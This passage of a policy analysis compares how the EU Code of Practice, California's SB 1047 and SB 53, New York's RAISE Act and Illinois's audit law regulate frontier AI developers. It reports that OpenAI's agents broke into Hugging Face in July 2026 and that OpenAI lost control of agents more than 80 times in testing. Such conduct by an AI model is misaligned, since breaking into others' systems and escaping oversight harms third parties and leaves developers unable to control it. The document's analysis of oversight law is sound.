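When the company puts the model on the market, it gives the AI Office a Model Report. The report contains a detailed argument that the risk is acceptable, the conditions under which that argument would no longer hold, and all the relevant test results. It also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can see what the model did, and describes how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months. Only national security law can justify redactions. A company that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version, so a model can reach the public before officials have the full report.

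Qualified outside evaluators must test the model as well, and they cannot depend on the company financially. There are two exceptions:

- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. It must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and raise no materially different risk scenarios.
- The company has searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. It must then allow for the additional uncertainty when it judges the risk.

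A reference model normally must have gone through the full assessment itself, but a model that was on the market before the Code was published can also qualify. For example, a company could compare a small new model with one it released in early 2025, as long as it had no reason to think the older model's risks were unacceptable. This exception avoids repeating work on weak models, and the most capable new models could hardly qualify for it. The second exception is more open to abuse because the company decides what counts as a search for an outside evaluator, although it must explain in the Model Report why it had none.

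After the release, outside evaluators get free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the first exception applies. The company normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

If a model contributes to a serious incident, directly or indirectly, the company must send the AI Office a first report within a set time:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
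- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights

The deadline for the first report runs from when the company learns of its model's involvement, so a company that investigates slowly has longer to report. However, it must also report if it suspects a link "with reasonable likelihood". The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 appears to fall under the five-day deadline, although it happened shortly before the AI Office gained enforcement powers. After the first report, the company must send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

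The public sees much less than the AI Office. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. CSET's criticism that this condition greatly limits outside scrutiny fits the text better than AI Frontiers' account, which describes publication as a requirement and counts it as an advance. California's law is stricter on this point because it requires every large developer to publish its framework.

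### What the Code adds to the companies' own frameworks

The table compares the chapter's main elements with the twelve company frameworks, as METR, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and AI Frontiers described them in 2025.

| Element of the Code | What companies already had | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework with tiers based on capabilities | Nine of twelve used capability thresholds | Close, though the Code requires measurable tiers |
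| No release or further development if the risk is unacceptable | Eight of twelve gave conditions for halting development | Partial |
| Four risks that every company assesses | Only Google DeepMind's framework covered all four | Goes beyond |
| Estimate of probability and severity | Mostly test scores compared with thresholds | Goes beyond |
| An executive who monitors risk and has no product or research duties | Only Anthropic described a similar role in detail | Goes beyond |
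| Internal assurance, such as an audit function | Seven of twelve scored zero on internal audit | Goes beyond |
| Outside evaluators by default | Seoul signatories only had to explain outsiders' role, "if at all" | Goes beyond |
| Unredacted report to a regulator | Public system cards, with contents the company chose | Goes beyond |

The two rows that match most closely contain the central idea of the companies' frameworks, that a company sets its own limits and acts when a model reaches them. The drafters adopted that procedure and added supervision, much as Braithwaite had proposed for other industries. Unlike the regulator in his scheme, the AI Office does not have to approve the framework it receives.

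Some of the additions are less strict than they look. The risk executive, for example, is part of a suggested arrangement that companies can adopt to show they have divided responsibilities properly, but they may choose a different one. The security commitment exempts a model if anyone can already download a more capable one. AI Frontiers points out that models a company uses only internally for research fall outside the AI Act, which regulates models on the EU market. The Code requires companies to assess a model during its development, but that helps little if the model never reaches the market.

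### The dispute over the list of risks

Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

The first draft, from November 2024, included large-scale discrimination and the automation of AI research in its main list of systemic risks. By the third draft, in March 2025, that list had shrunk to the present four. Automated AI research now comes under loss of control. Discrimination had moved to a longer list of risks for companies to consider. Rights groups objected, including the European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology, which argued that the change made protecting fundamental rights optional.

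The final text is somewhat firmer, and companies must look for further systemic risks under five headings from the Act: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Samwald and colleagues list examples including discrimination, loss of privacy, threats to free expression, intimate images made without consent and the concentration of power. The company must describe this search in its Model Report, so the AI Office can ask why it dismissed a risk.

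A company would usually have good legal grounds to conclude that discrimination is not a systemic risk. A systemic risk must be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, but much weaker models also discriminate, as the tests of face recognition showed years ago. A company could therefore argue that biased hiring advice is a real harm but not a systemic one. The opposing argument is that a capable model used by millions of people can spread the same bias much further than an older one. The Act's definition supports both arguments, because it mentions fundamental rights and a model's reach as well as its advanced abilities.

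It is unclear whether the drafters inherited this gap from the companies. That explanation fits the fact that most companies' frameworks left out unlawful discrimination. But the condition about advanced abilities, which EU legislators wrote, would have pushed any drafter to leave it out too. The Code also made covering manipulation mandatory, although most company frameworks had omitted it. The Commission seems to read the duties broadly, since the summary that Help Net Security quoted in August 2026 listed threats to fundamental rights alongside the four main risks.

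### Meta, xAI and the industry's complaint

Companies complained that the Code was too demanding. According to AI Frontiers, 46 chief executives signed a letter in the summer of 2025 asking for a two-year pause on the duties for general-purpose models. Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainty and that some of its measures went far beyond the scope of the AI Act. xAI, which signed only the Safety and Security chapter, said that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation, and called the copyright provisions an overreach.

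Kaplan had a point about some of the details. Article 55 requires companies to evaluate their models but does not require outside evaluators, whereas the Code normally does. The Code also covers matters that the article leaves open, such as a company's risk culture. But signing is voluntary, and a company that thinks the Code goes further than the law can show compliance in another way. Meta still has to carry out all four duties, and the AI Office may use the Code to judge whether its measures are sufficient. xAI's choice is harder to reconcile with the view that the industry objected mainly to the safety rules.

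The drafters' main answer was that the chapter was meant for few companies. In a statement issued with the Code and reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs wrote that they had designed the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers of the most advanced models. They acknowledged difficult trade-offs and legal constraints, but considered the result the best framework of its kind in the world. They also warned that the EU's computing threshold could soon cover hundreds of models and urged the Commission to raise it or find a better test. Prović estimated that about 33 models were already above the threshold. A duty that is reasonable for Google could be excessive for a small company with an ordinary model, so the drafters' defence partly depends on the threshold being raised or replaced, which only the Commission can do.

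Meta and the leading Chinese developers are not on the Commission's list of signatories, which includes Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. Those six companies and other signatories sit on a taskforce set up to make sure companies apply the Code consistently. The AI Office chairs the taskforce, which may also give its members a continuing say in how the Code is interpreted.

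### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties applied from August 2, 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models itself, restrict access to the market and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On July 31, two days before enforcement began, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported that OpenAI had set out how its safety, security and transparency work matched the Code.

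The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name its recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that officials had been very cooperative until then and now expected providers to have their documents ready. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can then test a model itself.

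The AI Office has also opened different reporting channels for different groups of outsiders. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), members of the public can use a complaint tool for AI systems under the Office's authority, but not for breaches of the duties on general-purpose models. Companies that build products on a model can complain about its provider. People who work with a provider can report anonymously through a secure inbox, which largely meets the chairs' recommendation for a special whistleblower channel.

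The chairs had also asked for a large increase in staff, to 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 working on the Act as a whole. *From Code to Compliance* likewise named expertise as the first challenge, because officials have to judge technical arguments from companies with far more resources. In October 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was still being criticised over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. The Model Reports could give officials evidence that legislatures lacked when they first borrowed the companies' concepts, but only if staff have time to read them.

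Article 56 provides for regular review of the Code, and the chairs wanted one about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. So far, the Commission seems to be clarifying the text rather than rewriting it. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on October 28, offers a legal interpretation and a checklist for the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for risk. The third draft made clear that an updated Code would bind existing signatories only if they signed it.

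## California: from SB 1047 to SB 53

EU officials can challenge a company's safety framework after the company submits it. California's first frontier AI bill, SB 1047, was stricter in some ways because it would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. State senator Scott Wiener got it through the legislature in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it that September. A year later, Newsom signed Wiener's second bill, SB 53, which leaves nearly every safety decision to the developer.

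### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. According to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol before training such a model, and keep the ability to shut the model down. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess the risks and put reasonable safeguards in place, subject to third-party auditing. A new state agency, the Board of Frontier Models, would have overseen the development of these models.

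SB 1047 would also have required operators of large computing clusters to check the identity of customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) lists these checks among the provisions that critics attacked, along with the shutdown requirement and the liability rules.

Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have sued a developer whose violation caused death, injury or damage to property, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty for a first violation could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or $50 million for a model trained with $500 million of computing power. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, whatever the model cost.

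The industry fought the bill hard, and 165 companies and organizations registered opposition, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025). OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models. Meta warned that the bill would discourage developers from releasing models openly, because they can't control how others use a model after downloading it. Eight of California's members of Congress also intervened, an unusual move for a state bill, according to Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026).

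In July 2024, Anthropic asked Wiener to amend SB 1047 so that enforcement would begin only after harm had occurred. It preferred to let companies design their own safety plans and to hold them liable if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe. Wiener accepted some of its changes, and Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. SB 53 later adopted Anthropic's proposal for self-written plans, but not its proposal for liability.

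In his veto message, Newsom agreed that California should adopt safety protocols and that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable", but he objected that the bill lacked an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to the technology industry's objections. Both explanations could be true, because the lack of evidence would also be a convenient reason for a governor who wanted to satisfy the companies.

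### "Trust but verify"

After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models to supply the missing analysis. Its final report (Bommasani et al., June 2025) based its principles on "an ethos of 'trust but verify.'" The state would rely on developers to manage the risks of their own models but make sure others could check their claims.

The findings in SB 53 cite the working group twice and repeat several of its themes, including whistleblower protection and incident reporting. The group also recommended third-party assessment, the most direct way to verify a company's claims. Wiener wrote the bill's safety provisions in response to the group's report, so they drew on an official source as well as the companies' practice. The final law relies much more on trusting companies than on verifying their claims, and the drafts show when legislators removed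 verification provisions.

### How the bill changed

SB 53 began as a bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, and the Senate passed an early version 37 to 0. The amended text of July 8, 2025 required developers to publish a safety and security protocol describing their testing procedures and safeguards "in specific detail", but it set no standard for the protocol's contents.

On July 16 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed strengthening the bill. Developers would have to include capability thresholds in their protocols, disclose when a model exceeded them and record what they did about it. They would also have to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control. Starting in 2030, outside auditors would check each year whether developers were following their own protocols. The committee chose 2030 to give the new AI auditing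 industry time to grow.

The bill then went through two rounds of amendments, on August 29 and September 5. The table shows the main changes.

| Subject | Before those amendments | As signed |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of the plan | Testing and safeguards "in specific detail" | How the developer "approaches" ten subjects |
| Reproducibility | Describe how far outsiders could reproduce the assessments | Not mentioned |
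| Outside audits | Every year from 2030 | Not required |
| Shutdown | Disclose whether the developer can do it | Not mentioned |
| Theft of a model's weights | Always reportable | Reportable if it results in death or injury |
| Assessments of internal use | Published | Confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
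| Revenue above which all duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |
| Deaths or serious injuries in a catastrophe | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

Some changes strengthened the bill. The casualty figure was lowered after Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the committee's chair, questioned it and told Wiener that a hundred deaths seemed like a lot. The final text also expressly required developers to "comply with" their published frameworks, while the July 8 text had required them only to "write, implement" and publish them.

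The definition of catastrophic risk narrowed in two other ways. In the July text, the harm could arise from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", but the final version kept only the single incident. Anthropic's 2023 policy had also excluded diffuse harm, but the fact that legislators cut a wider definition makes it less likely that they inherited the limit from the companies. The July text also covered a model that would "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", while the final text covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Criminals who direct each step of a model's attack on a power grid would therefore seem to fall outside that part of the definition.

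It is unclear who asked for the cuts. Wiener's communications director told the San Francisco Public Press that the changes came from discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. When the newspaper asked who had made particular edits, a spokesperson said staff were "unable to answer these questions". The Assembly passed the bill 57 to 7 on September 12, and the Senate passed the final version 29 to 8 the next day.

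Whoever asked for the deletions, bargaining explains them much better than inherited blind spots do. A committee had written the audit requirement into the bill two months before passage, and the state's own experts had recommended outside checks, so legislators knew about the idea when they removed it.

### What the companies asked for

Anthropic published its own proposal, *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, on July 7, 2025, and the amended SB 53 is dated July 8. The proposal suggested that a law cover only the largest developers, with cutoffs such as $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual spending. Each developer would publish a "secure development framework" for reducing severe risks and, when it released a model, a system card summarizing its tests. Lying about compliance with the framework would be illegal. Anthropic opposed detailed government standards because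 testing methods go out of date within months.

The central duties of SB 53 are nearly the same as those in Anthropic's proposal. Companies must publish a framework, summarize their tests when they release a model, and not mislead anyone about either. The law also requires them to report incidents to the state and send it summaries of the risks from internal use, which were not central to the proposal. Its revenue cutoff is five times the one Anthropic suggested, so fewer companies have to write a framework.

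This resemblance is weak evidence that Wiener copied Anthropic. The two texts appeared at almost the same time, and both followed the June report and two years of company frameworks. But Anthropic gave Wiener's office technical assistance, and by September it was the only leading developer that publicly supported the bill.

OpenAI asked Newsom to treat any company that complied with federal or international frameworks as complying with California's rules. SB 53 does this only for incident reporting. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting rules are at least as strict as California's, and a developer that follows it meets the state's reporting duty. SB 53 has no similar provision for international codes or for the duty to publish a safety framework, so signing the EU's Code does not excuse a company from publishing a framework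 in California.

Meta launched a super PAC, a political fundraising committee, to resist regulation, while Google took no public position on the bill. Trade groups opposed it more openly. A September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet opposed the bill unless it was amended, though the committee noted that some groups may not have had time to respond to the latest changes.

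### The ten subjects

Section 22757.12(a) of *Senate Bill No. 53* requires a large frontier developer to write, implement, comply with and publish a framework that describes how it approaches the following:

1. building national standards, international standards and industry best practices into the framework
2. defining capability thresholds for catastrophic risk, and assessing whether a model has reached them
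3. applying safeguards based on those assessments
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report
7. protecting unreleased model weights from tampering and theft
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
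9. setting up internal governance to make sure it does all this
10. managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight

The leading companies' frameworks already covered most of these subjects. A company could satisfy item 1 by explaining how it takes account of outside standards, without adopting any of them. Under item 5, a company could apparently write that it uses third parties only when it sees a need. Item 2 covers only the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer".

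The law sets no minimum level of safety. No provision requires a company to use a particular safeguard or withhold a dangerous model. The legislature seems to have known this, because it conceded in finding (p) that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", which is not among the duties the law imposes.

A large developer has three enforceable duties concerning its framework. It must publish a framework that covers the ten required subjects, follow it, and make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity.

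SB 53 penalizes a company for failing to publish, report, tell the truth or follow its framework. A company that did all four would owe nothing under this law even if its model contributed to a disaster, though other laws might make it liable. The San Francisco Public Press calculates that the $1 million maximum comes to $20,000 per life in an event that kills 50 people, but the penalty is for the violation rather than the deaths.

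### Duties below $500 million

A developer with a frontier model but revenue of $500 million or less doesn't need a framework, but it must publish the basic transparency report and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It may not retaliate against employees responsible for safety who report dangers. Contrary to CSIS's account, some duties do bind these smaller companies, and the law took effect on January 1, 2026. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) wrongly says that every frontier developer needs an internal channel for whistleblowers, when only large developers do.

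SB 53's penalty clause also covers only large frontier developers. A smaller developer that failed to report an incident would be breaking the law, but the state could not penalize it under that clause.

### A weak threshold

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in revenue trains a model with 3 x 10^26 operations. Its framework sets one biological threshold, which a model reaches only if it can design a new pathogen and direct its production from start to finish without human expertise. The company promises strong safeguards for models that reach the threshold and only its ordinary filters for models below it.

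The company tests the model, which fails two of the ten steps. But the model can guide a biology graduate through growing a known dangerous virus, which is the ability that other companies set their thresholds to catch. The company states in its published transparency report that the model did not reach the threshold and that no third party took part in the tests. It then releases the model with its ordinary filters.

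The company has apparently complied, because it has published a framework on all ten subjects, followed it and told the truth. The Attorney General might argue that a threshold set this high cannot "identify and assess" whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, which is its purpose under the statute. That argument has some force, but a court would have to decide what level of danger is too high, and the law gives no figure.

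Suppose a competitor sets its threshold at meaningful help to a biology graduate. Its model reaches the threshold, and the competitor releases the model two weeks before the promised safeguards are ready. The competitor has broken its own framework and could owe up to $1 million, although its model might be no more dangerous than the first company's. It now has a reason to set a less strict threshold next time. It could also have amended the framework before the release, since SB 53 gives a company 30 days to publish a material change and its justification.

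Publication is the main defence against this. Researchers, journalists and customers can compare the two thresholds, and a company with an absurdly weak one may damage its reputation. But they can compare only what the companies publish. SB 53 also gives the state no right to see what a company redacts, as SB 1047 would have done. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy paper, points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The paper also quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough."

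### The first year

The San Francisco Public Press counted five companies large enough to be fully covered when Newsom signed the law: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. METR's December 2025 list shows that all five had already published safety frameworks, so the duty to have one changed little for them. Anthropic also published a Frontier Compliance Framework for the California law that month, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

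The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first prominent accusation of a breach in February 2026, days after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that the company had treated as High in cybersecurity. The group alleged that OpenAI's framework required safeguards at that level against the model itself misbehaving, and that the company had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only to models that combined High cyber ability with the ability to work autonomously for long periods. It said it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could work autonomously for that long.

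The outcome depended on the meaning of a sentence that OpenAI had written and could rewrite. Courts normally interpret a statute by asking what the legislature meant, but here the company accused of breaking the rule had also written it. The law still had some value, because the Midas Project could allege a legal violation and not just a broken promise.

Wiener said that same month, about six weeks after the law took effect, that it was too soon to judge its effectiveness. The first serious test came in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Pho, the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, which in most cases requires death, injury or a catastrophe. The law therefore did not require a report on the best-known AI safety incident of its first year. The public can't yet tell how many incidents companies have reported, because the reports are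 exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must produce annual, anonymized summaries beginning on January 1, 2027.

In August, OpenAI called for a stronger law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, particularly attempts to get past another organization's security and reach confidential information. This was a real change from OpenAI's position on SB 1047. The proposal also closely fits OpenAI's own recent failure, and would make its competitors take the same precautions.

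Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in the autumn and sued the company on November 16. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the suit alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law by failing to secure and monitor its testing. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a challenge that every major AI lab had identified.

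These claims rest on older, broader laws than SB 53. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state is seeking $2,500 per defendant for each violation, far less than SB 53's maximum. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct. No court has ruled on the allegations. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful practices generally, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle support a claim under it. But a framework law like SB 53 does not easily fit a case about negligent testing, because a company can test carelessly without contradicting its framework.

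The state also seems to have learned more from the investigation than from the incident system. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These are the company's own reports, not confirmed attacks. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office says it still doesn't know the full extent of the problem because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions.

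California began to rebuild the verification that legislators had removed. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate auditors of AI companies. An auditor may not check its own earlier work or have a financial interest that would reasonably compromise its objectivity. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) notes that neither law requires a developer to obtain an audit. Nine days later, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend ways to require audits. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that some measures in the order, including a "kill switch", had been in the bill he vetoed.

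*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on implementing SB 53, calls the law a critical first step. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues want California to strengthen the organizations that evaluate models and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also leave open basic questions, such as which companies the law should cover and how detailed a framework must be. The answers determine how much the framework duty requires, and the statute largely leaves the level of detail to developers.

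Their view that SB 53 lets government bodies verify the companies' claims seems generous, because the law requires no audits and gives those bodies no right to see redacted text and no power to reject a weak threshold. A week later, the state's advisers went further and recommended that the state, not the companies, set baseline standards.

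## New York, Illinois and the federal drafts

California's SB 53 became a model for other legislatures before anyone could tell how well it worked. New York replaced much of its own frontier AI law with its text in March 2026, less than three months after SB 53 took effect. Illinois followed in July with a law that uses the same definitions and requires an annual audit. By then, two members of Congress had copied parts of SB 53 into a federal draft.

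### New York replaces its own text

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19 after lawmakers agreed to amend it. She objected in a memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

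| Subject | RAISE Act, June 2025 | RAISE Act, March 2026 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing cost, plus some cheaper models | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Revenue above which all duties apply | No revenue test | $500 million | $500 million |
| Deaths or serious injuries in a catastrophe | 100 or more | More than 50 | More than 50 |
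| Safety plan | Contents prescribed | Company's approach to listed subjects | Company's approach to listed subjects |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |

The "cheaper models" were distilled models, which learn by imitating a larger model's answers. CSIS thinks legislators added them because of DeepSeek's R1. Their removal means that New York's law, like California's, does not cover capable models below the computing threshold.

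New York's bill lost other provisions too. According to CSIS, one earlier version barred developers from deploying high-risk models, and another protected whistleblowers. Accounts differ on when the bill dropped its requirement for an annual outside audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists the audit among the act's requirements in December, while CSIS reports that legislators had removed it from the signed text. The final law, like California's, only requires companies to disclose how they use outside evaluators.

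Hochul's objection explains some of this. California's definitions make it clearer who has to comply, because a company can look up its revenue and count its training operations. But they do less to clarify what a safety plan must contain, and a lack of specificity can't explain a 90 percent cut in the maximum penalty. As in California, bargaining explains such cuts better than inherited blind spots do.

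The copying extended to small details. Mondaq notes that New York even took over California's clause on system cards and model cards.

New York kept or added several provisions that California lacks. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, will receive the reports and can write regulations, including further reporting requirements. Large developers must file a statement with the office every two years, and privately held ones must name in it everyone who owns at least 5 percent of the company.

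The 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's 15 days, but it applies only to a "critical safety incident", which New York defines much as California does. Loss of control or theft of a model's weights counts if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if a catastrophic risk has materialized, and deception by a model counts if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. California decided that the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face did not have to be reported, and New York would probably have reached the same conclusion if its law had been in force. New York's financial regulator could try to fix this by regulation, without waiting for the legislature.

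How far the office will use that power is uncertain. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) doubts, for practical and constitutional reasons, that a state financial regulator can supervise California software companies as rigorously as a federal department could.

### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, became law on July 6, 2026. Its definitions and its 15-day deadline for reporting most incidents follow California's. But starting in 2028, it also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. California's legislators removed a similar requirement from SB 53 before passing it.

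The auditor checks whether the company has complied with its own safety framework and reports any failures. Auditors who neglect their duties can face penalties. An audit would catch a company that skipped a promised test or published a misleading account of one, which outsiders usually can't detect. It would also give someone outside the company a reason to interpret an ambiguous promise, like the one in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

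The audit makes a framework more binding but does not improve its content, so a company with a weak capability threshold should still pass if it follows its framework.

Another problem, Bullock argues, is that the company chooses and pays its auditor, so auditors may compete to cause their customers the least trouble. The act requires "demonstrated competence" and audits that follow generally accepted standards, but it gives no Illinois agency explicit authority to define those terms. Bullock considers the provisions well designed and attributes the problem to the state's limited capacity. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the head of a technology trade group said at a December 2026 panel that lawmakers first need to define what an audit measures and against which standard.

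OpenAI supported SB 315, possibly because of its federal strategy. On June 2, 2026, it published a blueprint for federal legislation. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes the blueprint's first proposal as a "reverse federalism" that codifies recent and pending state laws. A company that wants Congress to adopt the states' rules benefits if those rules are similar and tolerable. An audit against OpenAI's own framework also lets the company keep control of the thresholds. These motives are inferred from what OpenAI proposed, and it may simply have thought audits were a good idea.

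### What nine texts have in common

CSIS compared nine texts, including six state bills: California's two, New York's, Illinois's, Michigan's H.B. 4668 and Massachusetts's S. 2630. The others were the safety chapter of the EU Code, the Seoul commitments and the proposal that Anthropic published in July 2025. All nine include four measures:

- the company writes and implements a safety framework
- it publishes the framework, sometimes in redacted form
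- it assesses the risks of its models
- it takes steps to reduce those risks

The agreement among the nine texts is less impressive than it would be if they had been written independently. A company wrote one of them, companies probably negotiated the wording of another, and lawmakers borrowed from each other. CSIS attributes the similarity to coevolution, in which the same companies and experts took part in several processes at once, rather than to the EU simply exporting its rules. That seems right, and it means that the ninth text adds little evidence to the first eight.

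Companies also carry out all four measures themselves. The texts differ on whether outsiders must be able to check the work or stop a release. Among the state bills still active, only those in Illinois and Michigan make outside audits mandatory, and Michigan's is far from approval. CSIS describes the shared measures as a minimum that the interested parties could accept.

Its other main finding is that the strictest bills failed while bills that mirrored industry practice became law. The obvious example is SB 1047, whose shutdown requirement appears in none of the newer bills. CSIS suspects a "lock-in effect", in which New York and Massachusetts moved quickly towards SB 53 once it had passed in its milder form. The finding rests on a handful of bills, and Illinois complicates it because its bill went further than California's and still passed.

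Utah's HB 286, which used California's thresholds, failed. It would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days, and it also included a plan for protecting children who use chatbots. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), it cleared a House committee without dissent. The White House then wrote to the Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the Senate even though it resembled existing practice.

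Bullock sees the state laws as a foundation for stronger ones and approves of their light touch, at least for now. As an example of the drawback, he notes that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its practices in cursory, general terms, and that California has no realistic way to demand the detail xAI's competitors provide.

### An order, an accord and a draft

The federal government first tried to stop state AI laws without replacing them. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on such laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband money.

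The administration became more interested in frontier safety after Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April 2026. Officials briefly considered requiring government review before release, but the executive order issued at the start of June created only a voluntary programme, led by the National Security Agency, to evaluate the offensive cyber abilities of frontier models. On June 12, the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock calls this a de facto licensing regime with no due process. Under a published statute, even one full of company concepts, developers would at least know in advance what the government could do.

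In September, Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, so companies are not legally required to follow it.

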